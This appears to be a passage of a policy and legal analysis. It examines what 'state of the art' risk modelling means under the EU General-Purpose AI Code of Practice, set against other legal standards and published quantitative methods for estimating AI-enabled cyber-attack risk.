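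The Advocate General, who advises the Court, had used two examples to explain when research is accessible. A company could hardly miss research that an American university published in an English-language international journal, but it could reasonably be unaware of work that a researcher in Manchuria published only in Chinese, in a journal that did not circulate outside the region. The Advocate General also thought that a single dissenting expert could be enough to put producers on notice, since lone opinions sometimes turn out to be right.

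Under this test, the university's simulation counts from the day the group publishes it, even if no company uses it. If the simulation would have revealed a route into hospital networks, a company could not claim that nobody could have foreseen that route. In a 2001 case about infected blood, however, an English judge thought that unpublished research kept inside one company was not accessible. This would protect the competitors of an AI company that kept its best risk-modelling method secret, but would do little to protect the company itself.

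The defence is a limited guide to Measure 3.3 because it concerns knowledge of a defect, requires no particular method of looking for one, and is applied by courts only after someone has suffered harm. It is becoming more relevant to AI, however, because a new Product Liability Directive covers software and keeps a version of the defence. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under its recitals, the standard is still the most advanced accessible knowledge, not what the company actually knew.

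### Best available techniques for industrial emissions

The EU's rules for factories and power stations go furthest in turning a changing standard into definite requirements. The Industrial Emissions Directive of 2010 requires operators to use "best available techniques" and defines each word. "Techniques" covers both the technology and the way a plant is designed, built, run and closed down. "Available" means developed at a scale that allows the industry to use the technique under economically and technically viable conditions, taking costs and advantages into account. The technique need not be in use in the operator's country if the operator can reasonably get it. "Best" means most effective in protecting the environment as a whole.

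An annex to the directive lists criteria for choosing the techniques, including whether a comparable process has succeeded on an industrial scale, how much energy the technique uses, and how long it would take to introduce. The directive has a separate category, "emerging techniques", for newer methods that could perform better or save money once commercially developed. In the invented example, the pathway calculation would probably be an available technique and the simulation an emerging one.

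Officials do not have to apply this definition from scratch in every case, because an organised exchange of information gives it content for each industry. The exchange brings together national governments, companies, environmental groups and the Commission. A bureau at the Commission's research centre in Seville runs it through a technical working group, in roughly these steps:

1. The group agrees on the scope of the work and on the pollutants that matter most.
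2. Plants fill in questionnaires about their emissions, techniques, operating conditions and costs.
3. The bureau compares the results and drafts a reference document, on which the members comment.
4. At a final meeting the group tries to agree on the best available techniques and on the emission levels that plants using them achieve. If members disagree and can support their position with data, the bureau records a "split view".
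5. A forum of the same interests gives an opinion, and a committee of national governments votes on the conclusions. The Commission then adopts them as a legal decision.

The conclusions are binding, but the reference document, which can run to hundreds of pages, is not. National authorities must use the conclusions as the reference for permits, and must normally set limits that keep emissions within the range the conclusions give. For mercury from large existing coal-fired power stations, for example, the 2017 conclusions gave a range of less than 1 to 4 micrograms per cubic metre of gas, as a yearly average. An operator can choose any equipment that meets the limit, because permits may not prescribe a particular technology.

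Authorities have four years after publication to update the permits and make sure plants comply. They may allow higher emissions if a plant's location, local environment or technical characteristics would make the cost disproportionate to the environmental benefit, but they must give reasons. A 2024 revision requires authorities to set the strictest limits a plant can achieve within the range.

The process remains political even when experts agree. Poland challenged the 2017 conclusions for large combustion plants, and the EU's General Court annulled them in 2021 because the Commission had used the wrong voting rule in the committee. The court kept them in force until the Commission could adopt a replacement.

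An advantage of this system for AI is that one identifiable body compares techniques, publishes its reasons and gives companies a date by which to change. But the system is slow. A reference document usually takes several years to write, the Commission aims to revise each one within eight years, and plants then have four years to comply. The greater obstacle is that AI risk cannot be measured directly, the way inspectors can measure mercury in a chimney. Two risk models of the same AI model may give different probabilities of an attack on a hospital, and no instrument shows which is closer to the truth. The Seville experts also draw on data from many plants, whereas only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models.

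### American frontier AI laws

California and New York rely mostly on disclosure instead. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), which reproduces the text, the law's main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the AI Act's threshold. These developers must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes, among other things, how they approach "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices".

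A company could read this clause as requiring it only to describe its approach, even if it incorporates very little. A regulator could answer that "incorporating" presupposes that the company incorporates something. On either reading, SB 53 does not specify how many developers make a consensus, who records it, or what happens when it conflicts with a published standard. Its standard is also lower than the Code's, which places the state of the art beyond best practice. Another clause encourages developers to make disclosures consistent with industry best practices or better, but this is "not required".

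The law defines the harm to assess more precisely. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, a model acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or certain serious crimes, or a model evading control. The gang's attack on hospitals might fall outside this definition, however many patients died, if its members directed the attack themselves and used the model only as a tool. The Code covers a large-scale attack of that kind whether people or the model direct it.

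For the risks SB 53 covers, a developer must define capability thresholds, assess whether its models reach them, review the results before release and publish summaries. It must also assess risks from using models inside the company. To avoid setting arbitrary thresholds, the developer needs some account of how a capability could lead to 50 deaths. But the law does not require it to write out pathways, estimate probabilities or justify its choice of method. Jackson and colleagues criticise both SB 53 and the EU AI Act for calling for risk assessment while largely leaving the method undefined.

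New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally stricter. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes the earlier bill as requiring reasonable safeguards and forbidding the release of models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Amendments she signed in March 2026 bring the act close to California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

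The current text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's clause on standards and best practices almost word for word. However, it requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them, rather than how it "approaches" them, which gives an official slightly more reason to send back a vague answer. Both laws define catastrophic risk the same way, and neither specifies a method. A developer that fails to follow its own framework risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, so in practice a company that promises demanding risk modelling takes on more legal risk than one that promises little.

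New York differs more in its institutions. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services may adopt rules to implement the act, and could perhaps explain in them what an industry consensus is. It could hardly turn a duty to describe methods into a duty to use a particular one. The office is new. In September, Spangler (2026) reported its first full-time hire in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. By mid-November it had opened registration for large developers, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

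California has no comparable way to update the substance of its law. Its Department of Technology must review each year whether the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" still reflect technological developments and accepted standards. The review concerns which companies the law should cover, not how they assess risk. Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted any federal law to go further by letting agencies start formal standard-setting and hold companies to the resulting standards.

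Illinois has since enacted a broadly similar law that also requires independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). But it too only encourages companies to match best practices in disclosure, as Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes.

A company may well write one document to cover both the EU's Code and California's SB 53. The *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, shows what this could look like, with passages colour-coded for each. METR reads the Code as requiring developers to meet and exceed best practices, and says it does not believe its own example is state of the art. A document that satisfies the California clause could therefore still fall short of the Code.

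### The Seoul commitments

Companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The AI Act's final adoption came on the same day, and the other AI-specific texts came later. Jackson and colleagues count 16 developers among the signatories. The commitments are voluntary, and no regulator enforces them.

In them, companies promised to assess risks across a model's life, including before deployment, and to consider the model's capabilities, the context of its use and how well safeguards work. They also promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation. Finally, they promised to contribute to and take into account "emerging best practice, international standards, and science" on identifying, assessing and mitigating risk.

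This promise is looser than the Code's, because a company can take a new method into account and then decide not to use it. But it goes beyond settled practice, since "emerging" practice is by definition not yet generally accepted and "science" could include the university's simulation. The commitments do not specify how to estimate a risk, how to compare methods or who would judge whether a company had overlooked a better one.

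### The definitions side by side

In the table, "prior acceptance" means that a method must already have general support among practitioners before it counts.

| Term and source | Who sets the content | Does cost count? | Is prior acceptance needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generally recognised technical rules (Kalkar) | Most practitioners | Not separately, though common practice tends to reflect it | Yes |
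| State of the art (Kalkar) | Authorities and courts, on expert evidence | Depends on the statute; yes in German emissions law | No |
| State of science and technology (Kalkar) | Mainly the licensing authority, from the latest research | No | No |
| State of the art (ISO 14971) | The medical and technical community, through accepted good practice | Not in the definition; EU device law has restricted it | Yes |
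| State of the art (GDPR, Article 32) | The organisation at first, then regulators and courts | Yes, explicitly | No, but regulators look to what the market offers |
| State of scientific and technical knowledge (product liability, C-300/95) | Courts, from accessible research | No | No |
| Best available techniques (Industrial Emissions Directive) | An expert exchange, then a vote by governments and a Commission decision | Yes, in the definition and in exceptions for single plants | No, but a technique must be viable at industrial scale |
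| Standards and industry-consensus best practices (SB 53, RAISE Act) | Standards bodies and the developers themselves | Not mentioned | Yes for best practices; standards need formal adoption |
| Emerging best practice, international standards and science (Seoul commitments) | Each company, with no enforcing authority | Not mentioned | No |

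## What the Code means by "state of the art"

The Code defines "state of the art" itself, so none of these other laws determines what Measure 3.3 means. The definition depends on the glossary entry for "best practice", and the entry for "appropriate" uses both terms. Two of the Code's recitals (the opening paragraphs that set out its principles) add qualifications.

### Three linked definitions

The lowest level is best practice, which the glossary of the *Code of Practice* defines as the methods "accepted amongst providers" of models with systemic risk as the best for assessing and mitigating such risks at a given time. Only those providers' opinions count, so a method they accept as the best would still qualify even if every university researcher in the field thought it was poor.

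The test is whether providers accept a method, which can differ from whether they use it. In the invented example, most companies use a ratings table to model attacks on hospitals. If their staff agree that the pathway calculation is better and avoid it only because it takes more work, then it is arguably the best practice, even though only two companies use it. The glossary doesn't specify how many providers must accept a method or how to find out which methods they accept.

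The next level is the state of the art, which the glossary places at the "forefront" of the field and "beyond best practice". The entry does not specify whose opinion counts. "Forefront" suggests a group of leading methods rather than a single one, so two quite different methods could both qualify. It is less clear whether the term refers to the newest methods or the most reliable ones.

Under the Code, a measure is "appropriate" if it is "suitable and necessary" for its purpose, whether the company relies on best practice, the state of the art, or a more innovative approach that goes beyond it. Best practice may therefore be enough where the Code requires only an appropriate measure, but it is not enough in itself where the Code requires methods that are "at least state-of-the-art".

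Under the Code, risk scenarios, risk tiers and safety mitigations need only be appropriate, while model evaluation, risk modelling and risk estimation must be at least state of the art. On a literal reading, a company may protect the public with filters that its competitors consider best practice, but must analyse the risk with methods that are better than best practice. There is a reasonable case for being stricter about analysis, because a company that misjudges the risk can't tell which filters are appropriate.

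Under recital (a), appropriate measures will "often" require at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the systemic risk. For example, if an AI model could not write working code at all, a short argument might be enough to rule out the risk that it would help with software attacks on hospitals. The company in the running example can't use this exception, because its model broke into 40 of 100 practice networks.

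The legal basis for applying the exception to risk modelling is also weak. The exception appears in a recital about appropriate measures, whereas Measure 3.3 requires state-of-the-art methods without exception. In EU legislation, recitals help with interpretation but cannot override the operative provisions. The Code is not legislation, but the AI Office might read it in the same way. Recital (i) gives the exception some support, because it requires every measure to be interpreted in light of the objective of assessing and mitigating systemic risks, and an elaborate risk model of an attack that cannot happen does little for that objective.

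Under Recital (f), an innovation should count as advancing the state of the art if the provider can demonstrate that it achieves "equal or superior safety or security outcomes" by more efficient means. A more efficient method can therefore qualify without being more accurate. This test is fairly easy to apply to a filter, because the provider can attack the old filter and the new one and count the failures. It is harder to apply to a risk model, which prevents nothing by itself and so has no safety outcome of its own to compare. The provider would probably have to show that the more efficient method leads to equally good decisions, for example that it would have led to the same safeguards on earlier AI models.

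### The puzzle of universal adoption

Suppose that the pathway calculation wins over the whole industry. The definitions then seem to lead to an absurd result:

1. Every provider accepts the pathway calculation as the best way to model the risk of cyber-attacks.
2. Methods that providers accept as the best are best practice, so the pathway calculation is best practice.
3. The state of the art goes beyond best practice.
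4. The pathway calculation is therefore not state of the art.
5. Measure 3.3 requires methods that are at least state of the art.
6. Every provider that relies on the pathway calculation therefore breaches Measure 3.3.

A company that complied one day could be in breach the next, without any change in its method, because the last competitor to doubt that method changed its mind. If no better method existed, no company could comply. Companies would also have a reason not to endorse good methods publicly.

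The weak point is the move from step 3 to step 4, which assumes that a state-of-the-art method must be more advanced than anything the providers have accepted. *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (Eder, Oueslati and colleagues, 2026) argues that the wider community of experts, including scholars and civil society, establishes the state of the art, not provider practice alone. On this view, best practice needs only the providers' approval, while the state of the art needs the approval of people outside the companies. "Beyond" refers to this wider approval and does not require a more advanced method. The pathway calculation can have both kinds of approval, so agreement among providers does not prevent it from being state of the art, though that agreement is not enough to qualify it either.

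Other parts of the Code support this reading. Recital (f) recommends considering successful innovations for "wider adoption", which would make little sense if a method stopped being state of the art once it was widely adopted. Recital (e) notes the advantages of companies sharing evaluation methods.

The drafters probably thought of methods as ranked from less to more advanced, with the state of the art as one level in that ranking. The glossary entry for "appropriate" mentions innovative methods that go "beyond the state of the art", where "beyond" plainly means "more advanced than". Recital (a) also contrasts the state of the art with "less advanced" methods.

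A simpler reply is that the state of the art still ranks above best practice, but the phrase "that goes beyond best practice" may describe where the forefront usually is, without excluding a method that everyone has come to accept. When practice catches up with research, the two levels coincide until someone invents a better method. This reply also avoids the absurd result, but it gives the AI Office less guidance because it doesn't indicate whose judgement to consult. Either reply is more plausible than the literal reading, under which a good method would become unlawful once it was widely accepted. Marta Ziosi, who co-wrote the 2026 memo, was a vice-chair in the drafting, so the memo is some evidence of what the drafters intended, but it has no official status.

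For now, the puzzle is theoretical for risk modelling, because Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on what best practices should involve. The immediate difficulty is that, if providers have not accepted any method as the best, a company could describe even a crude method as "beyond" best practice. Only the word "forefront" would count against that description.

### Detailed rules for evaluations, few for risk modelling

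The Code applies the phrase "at least state-of-the-art" to both model evaluations and risk modelling. For evaluations, the drafters added enough detail, much of it in Appendix 3, that an official can often check compliance without deciding what the phrase means.

| | Model evaluations | Risk modelling |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of methods | Eight kinds, including benchmarks, adversarial testing and studies of human uplift | None |
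| Criteria of quality | Internal validity, external validity and reproducibility | None beyond "at least state-of-the-art" |
| Staff and resources | Indicative qualifications; adequate access to the AI model, time, computing power and staff | Only a general duty to resource risk management |
| Outside involvement | Independent evaluators, with two exceptions | Not required |
| Content of the Model Report | All relevant results, how the company ran and scored the tests, comparisons with human performance where applicable, and random samples | A description of the results and anything relevant to understanding them |
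| Detailed description kept for the AI Office | Required, for at least 10 years | Not on the list |
| Effect of a better method | A named example of a reason to update the Model Report | A reason only if it suggests that the assessment is materially inaccurate |

Officials can use the three criteria of quality to ask a company specific questions. Internal validity means the results are as accurate as possible within the test setting, which a company can show with large samples, repeated runs and proof that the test questions were not in the training data. External validity means the results are a fair guide to behaviour outside the test, so the company might document how its practice networks differ from a real hospital's. Reproducibility means other people can get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions.

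Risk models could be checked in a similar way. A second team could start from the same facts about gangs and hospitals and see whether it arrives at similar pathways, and analysts could compare the predictions with past attacks. But the glossary defines this standard of rigour only for model evaluations. Neither Measure 3.3 nor the appendix requires risk models to be reproducible, so an official who rejected one because nobody had reproduced it would need to argue that reproducibility is part of being state of the art.

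The last row of the table affects how quickly a company must change its method. Under Measure 7.6, a company must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risk no longer holds. The listed examples of such grounds include a material improvement in evaluation methods, but not an improvement in risk-modelling methods. A company that learned of a better way to model hospital attacks could therefore wait to see whether the new method cast serious doubt on its old result, although it might have to try the method to find out.

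The update due every six months for the most capable models only partly closes this gap. The company must go through the full risk assessment again, but it need not repeat parts that are "still appropriate", and a method that is only best practice can be appropriate. An official could answer that Measure 3.3 sets the higher standard and that an outdated risk model is not appropriate for its purpose. The company must also assess its Framework at least every 12 months and keep it at least state of the art. But the Framework needs only a high-level description of how the company assesses risk, so it might not show which method the company uses.

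Under Measure 10.1, the AI Office can find out by asking the company why it chose its method. The company need not keep these reasons in one place and may compile them on request. This saves paperwork but makes it harder to tell whether the company compared methods before choosing one or worked out its reasons afterwards.

The European Commission describes the chapter as outlining "concrete state-of-the-art" practices. The rules on evaluations fit that description, but Measure 3.3 is not concrete enough for a company to follow without choosing its own method.

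### How the wording changed

The drafters changed the test for "state of the art" between drafts and made risk modelling compulsory only at the end. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Published first draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the November 2024 draft required "best-in-class evaluation practices".

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* defined "state of the art" differently for different activities. An evaluation method was state of the art if most AI safety researchers would accept it as one of the best indicators of what a model can do, tends to do or causes. Techniques for analysing risk could qualify by drawing on existing standards or "recognised best practices in risk management". A state-of-the-art Framework had to incorporate the best known procedures but did not have to be the most detailed, thorough or conservative one. The draft also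 proposed numerical targets, for example that 80% of the evaluations a company used for its highest risk tier should be state of the art. It set no target for risk modelling, which it mentioned only as an example of a rigorous method.

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* replaced these tests with a single definition. A method was state of the art if there was an objective and reasonable consensus in the relevant industry that it reflected the forefront of research, technology and practical experience, or if the AI Office confirmed this in guidance. The drafters dropped the numerical targets, in several cases because companies could have gamed them. They suggested risk modelling as one way to build risk scenarios, and in the notes to the draft they described such methods as useful but "not mandatory". Elsewhere they called the state of the art in systemic risk assessment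 "under-developed".

The final Code made it compulsory for companies to use state-of-the-art risk modelling, but removed from the definition of "state of the art" both arbiters of whether a method qualifies. Recital (i) still requires readers to interpret the chapter in accordance with guidance from the AI Office, but the definition no longer lets a method qualify through such guidance.

This history helps with the puzzle of universal adoption, which could hardly have arisen under the earlier drafts. In the second draft, recognised best practice was one source of the state of the art for risk analysis, and in the third an industry consensus was enough to establish it. In the final text, agreement among providers determines only the lower level, best practice. This suggests the drafters wanted someone other than the providers to have a say in the state of the art, as Eder and colleagues propose,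 though I am inferring this because the final text lacks the explanatory notes that came with the drafts.

Industry criticism of the third draft was mostly about detail, judging by *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register. The paper describes the science of AI evaluation as "nascent" and argues that criteria for evaluators should be optional until there are verifiable standards. It does not object to the definition of the state of the art, but there was less to object to at that stage, because an industry consensus still counted and risk modelling was still optional. The paper's reasoning implies that a compulsory standard for risk modelling would also be premature. The drafters could reply that a flexible phrase lets them regulate an immature field without fixing criteria too early.

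Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, was more worried about delay. In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, he proposed updating the Code every quarter and letting companies follow a version up to one quarter old. He expected the Code to fall far behind the state of the art if it was updated less often. The planned reviews may be two years apart, so between reviews the Code has to rely on the phrase "state of the art" to keep the standard current. Brundage also wanted large companies to publish their best practices, whereas the second draft set a target of sharing them with ten other parties. Publication would make it easier for outsiders to judge which methods are state of the art.

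Some people in civil society see the open wording as an opportunity. In *A call for better risk modelling*, Jan and Charbel point out that academics and civil society can raise the standard for companies by improving the state of the art, and they mention Measure 3.3 as one place where this could work. Their plan depends on who validates a method. If that were up to the providers, a better method from a university would have no legal effect until they accepted it.

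### Five hard cases

The definition is unclear in at least five situations: an unpublished in-house method, a new paper that nobody has reproduced, a method that every provider uses, two rival methods with no ranking, and a small provider that cannot afford the leading method.

A company might develop its own way of modelling attacks on hospitals, find that it fits past incidents better than any published method, and keep it secret. The glossary does not require publication, and the method might even be one of the "more innovative" ones that go beyond the state of the art. For evaluations, the second draft expressly took account of methods available only inside a company. But if the state of the art requires validation by outside experts, this method has not had any. The reading that solves the problem of universal adoption therefore makes this case harder. The company could let the AI Office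 or a few independent specialists examine the method in confidence. Its competitors can hardly be at fault for not using a method they do not know about.

Whether a company that adopts the university's new simulation of criminal gangs complies is a separate question from whether a company that ignores it is in breach, but the Code has only one phrase for both. A paper from last week is at the forefront of research in the sense that it is new, but its results may be wrong. Since the forefront can include more than one method, a company could probably keep using the pathway calculation while it examined the simulation, but never looking at the simulation would be harder to defend. A company that switched at once because of a single paper would also be taking a risk, because it could not yet point to anyone who had checked the results. Under the third draft, neither company would have needed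 to worry until an industry consensus or the AI Office supported the simulation.

Providers may all use the same method for good or bad reasons. If they all use the pathway calculation and independent experts also consider it the best available, they comply under either reply to the puzzle. If they all use the ratings table because it is cheap and nobody wants to go first, they all fall short, because better methods exist. That result is defensible, since a regulator applying a standard based on industry custom could never find a whole industry deficient. The drafters may well have placed the state of the art beyond best practice for this reason. To tell the two situations apart, the AI Office would need evidence of how well the methods work, because it could learn little from how many providers use them.

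Suppose the pathway calculation puts the yearly chance of a successful attack at 2%, a carefully run panel of security experts puts it at 10%, and specialists can't agree on which method is better. If "forefront" means the single best method, no company can show that it complies, but if it includes both, a company can pick the one with the lower figure. The second interpretation fits the word better, and other rules limit the harm it could do. The company must be able to justify its choice, and its safety margin under Measure 4.1 must account for uncertainties in the risk assessment. A company that knew of the 10% estimate and set its margin as if 2% were certain would struggle to meet that requirement. But Measure 3.3 does not clearly require a company to try both methods, so it might never learn the other figure.

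The Code lets small and medium-sized companies put less detail in their Model Reports, give a single board member the main responsibility for overseeing risk, and ask the AI Office for support with external evaluations. Measure 3.3 has no such allowance, and the exception in recital (a) depends on how low the risk is, not on how much money the company has. However, recital (h) states that simplified ways of complying should be possible where proportionate, and a small provider could ask the AI Office to apply that principle to its risk modelling.

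A good argument against a lower general standard for small companies is that an AI model gives a gang attacking a hospital the same help whether its developer has 60 employees or 6,000. Brundage complained that the second draft was often more lenient towards small companies and open-source developers for no clear safety reason. For example, it set larger companies a target of spending 10% of research hours on exploratory safety work and small ones a target of zero.

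A small provider would do better to rely on recital (f) and show that a cheaper method works as well for its purposes, or to share the cost with others. Much of a risk model of hospital attacks concerns gangs, software and backups, and this part is the same whichever AI model the gang uses. Several small companies could pay for it together, and each could add the test results for its own model.

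## The risk-modelling methods proposed so far

Researchers have published several methods that a company could present as state-of-the-art risk modelling, and three are detailed enough to follow. The first estimates how much harm an AI model adds in a year, the second estimates the probability that harm exceeds a limit, and the third is used to find harms that nobody has thought to assess. All three adapt tools that safety engineers developed for older technologies.

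### Tools from older industries

A fault tree starts from an unwanted event and works backwards to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. Analysts use an AND gate where every cause must occur and an OR gate where one is enough. In the invented hospital case, the gang can destroy patient records only if it gets into the network AND defeats the backups, and it can get in through a software flaw OR with a stolen password. Suppose the flaw works 40% of the time and the password 20%, independently. The chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.6 × 0.8), or 52%. If the gang then has a 50% chance of defeating the backups, it succeeds 26% of the time.

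An event tree runs in the opposite direction. It starts from an initiating event, such as the gang's entry into the network, and branches at each safeguard according to whether it works. Staff may or may not notice the intruders, and the backups may work or fail, so two safeguards give four possible outcomes, each with its own probability and harm.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study used both fault trees and event trees. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, by Jackson and colleagues, it was the first large-scale use of these trees to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system. The analysts divided a reactor accident into smaller events, gave each a probability, and used the trees to combine these into a probability for the whole accident. This gave them an estimate for a kind of accident with too few past cases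 to calculate one directly. AI researchers now want to do the same, and Jackson and colleagues name the study as a particular inspiration.

A Bayesian network is a more flexible diagram, with arrows showing which variables influence others. Each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on the variables pointing to it. Analysts can enter new evidence about any variable and recalculate the rest. Suppose half of all gangs are skilled, and that skilled gangs break into a hospital's network 80% of the time and unskilled ones 20%. Once analysts learn that a gang has broken in, the probability that it is skilled rises from 50% to 80%, and their estimates of its chances of success at later steps rise too.

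The older tools assume that analysts can list in advance how a system might fail. That is hard for an AI model, because its developers can't fully explain how it works and its behaviour can change with new training or new tools. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) compares the task to assessing a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while it runs. The problem is less severe for criminal misuse, because analysts can draw the tree for the attack and treat the AI model as changing the probabilities in it.

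### From scenarios to yearly harm

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation SaferAI, describes six steps that lead from a list of possible attacks to a figure for yearly harm.

The analysts begin by choosing risk scenarios. They combine types of attacker, target and attack, which gives 560 combinations in the team's cyber example. They then drop implausible combinations, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded military targets, and favour attacks that have been common or that AI seems likely to make easier, more frequent or newly possible.

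They then build a risk model for each scenario from four factors: how many attackers try it, how often each one tries in a year, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much harm a success does. To estimate the chance of success, they split the attack into steps and multiply the probabilities of completing each one. Deciding how finely to split the attack is difficult. Experts find small steps easier to judge, and analysts can match them more closely to tests of an AI model. But each expert may imagine a different way of carrying out a small step, so the combined estimate may not match any attack that could really happen.

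The next step is to estimate a baseline, the value of every factor in a world where attackers get little or no help from AI. The analysts base these estimates on past rates and incident reports, and an expert in the field reviews them. To test this review, Murray and colleagues sent one cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons given for them. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one expert, and a false figure may be much easier to spot than an honest one that is somewhat too high.

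To estimate uplift, the increase in attackers' chances of success or in the scale of harm that comes from using AI, the analysts need evidence of what AI models can do. They use benchmarks, standard sets of tasks that they can run cheaply on many models. Experiments that compare people working with and without AI would measure uplift more directly, but they cost more and go out of date with each new model. For each factor, the analysts choose the most relevant benchmark and rank its tasks by difficulty.

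No data connect a benchmark score to the probability that a real attack succeeds, so the team relies on expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining estimates from experts and combining them. Each expert considers about five tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, the expert assumes that it is the hardest one an AI model can solve more than nine times out of ten, and estimates how likely a criminal group with full access to that model would be to complete a given step of the attack. The experts answer alone, discuss their answers and answer again. Each time, they give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two values.

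The experts' answers form a curve that maps test results to probabilities, which analysts can reuse when a new AI model comes out. An earlier study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), tried the procedure with one benchmark and one factor. A full risk model takes much more effort, with each expert working part-time for up to a month.

Finally, the analysts turn each expert's answers into a probability distribution, which shows how plausible the expert finds each value. A computer then draws one value at random for every factor, calculates the harm, and repeats this many times, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. For quantities with no natural upper limit, the analysts use a distribution with a mean of (a + 4m + b)/6, where a and b are the lowest and highest possible values and m is the most likely one. Suppose an expert thinks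 that the number of gangs attacking hospitals is most likely to be 100, but could be as low as 50 or as high as 300. The mean is (50 + 400 + 300)/6, or 125, which is higher than the expert's best guess. A company that multiplied only the experts' best guesses could therefore understate the risk.

A simpler calculation with single invented figures shows how the factors combine:

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Multiplied by |
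|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs that attack hospitals | 100 | 120 | 1.2 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 8% | 1.6 |
| Harm per successful attack | €1 million | €1.2 million | 1.2 |
| Expected harm per year | €10 million | about €34.6 million | about 3.5 |

Without AI, the expected harm is 100 × 2 × 0.05 × €1 million = €10 million a year. With AI, it is 120 × 3 × 0.08 × €1.2 million, or about €34.6 million a year. The total more than triples even though no single factor doubles. If the company had counted only the change in the chance of success, it would have estimated €16 million and missed about three quarters of the added harm.

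The method is best at estimating how much harm an AI model adds in a given scenario, and through which factor. It is less good at estimating how bad a single year could be. Murray and colleagues hope to support claims of the form "X % probability of >$Y in annual cyber damages", but their simulation covers only the experts' uncertainty about average annual damage. Even if every expert agreed on an average of €10 million, one year might bring €2 million in damage and another €50 million. The team acknowledges that its method probably underestimates total harm where rare disasters account for much of it, and recommends modelling those disasters separately.

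Murray and colleagues admit other gaps. Their choice of scenarios favours familiar attacks, which they think is defensible over a period of 12 months. They treat some factors as independent that probably are not; for example, an attack that succeeds more often may attract more gangs. They also cannot yet combine their scenarios into an estimate of total cyber risk, which a company would want when deciding whether to release an AI model.

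Murray and colleagues describe a 2025 framework in which Rodriguez and colleagues estimate the resources an attack takes instead of its probability. Rodriguez's team drew on more than 12,000 real incidents, looked for steps that take at least 10% of an attacker's total resources, and measured how much AI reduces the resources needed for those steps. This shows where AI saves attackers the most effort, but someone must still estimate how many more attacks would follow. Murray and colleagues consider the two approaches complementary.

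### Nine risk models of cyber-attacks

A companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applied the six steps to nine scenarios. These range from phishing (tricking people with deceptive messages) by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states, and include ransomware attacks on small and large companies and sabotage of small and large infrastructure. The study measured all harm in US dollars. It divided the attacks into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' actions under 14 aims, such as gaining access or moving through a network.

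The team chose two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 puzzles of the kind used in security competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. Neither tests how well an AI model deceives people, so the experts had to infer that from the model's technical skill.

Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the team approached took part. They provided estimates for only one of the nine risk models, which concerned ransomware attacks on small businesses. Each expert had to make 50 estimates for it, with ten factors and five tasks per benchmark. For the other eight risk models, the team had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 make the estimates in the role of five invented cybersecurity professionals. One human expert checked these estimates for implausible values.

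The study compares attackers at three levels of AI capability: those with no useful AI, those with the best AI of October 2025, and those with a model that can reliably do every task in both benchmarks. It does not rank AI models against each other. At the middle level, the best scores were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench, from two different AI systems. AI models have advanced a great deal since then, so the highest level is probably a better guide to the risk now.

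In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of October 2025 raised the expected harm above the baseline, and the estimates were higher still at the top level. The team found no consistent sign that AI helps unskilled attackers more than skilled ones. None of the four factors contributed most to the increase in every scenario, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor.

The team estimated each factor's contribution by comparing the logarithms of the increases, which suits factors that multiply. In the table above, this method attributes about 38% of the increase to the chance of success, 33% to the number of attempts, and 15% each to the number of gangs and the harm per attack.

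Phishing by amateurs showed the largest increase at the October 2025 level. The simulated experts attributed this to AI's ability to write personal messages and gather information about victims. That is plausible, but the two benchmarks do not test deception, so the evidence for this increase is some of the weakest.

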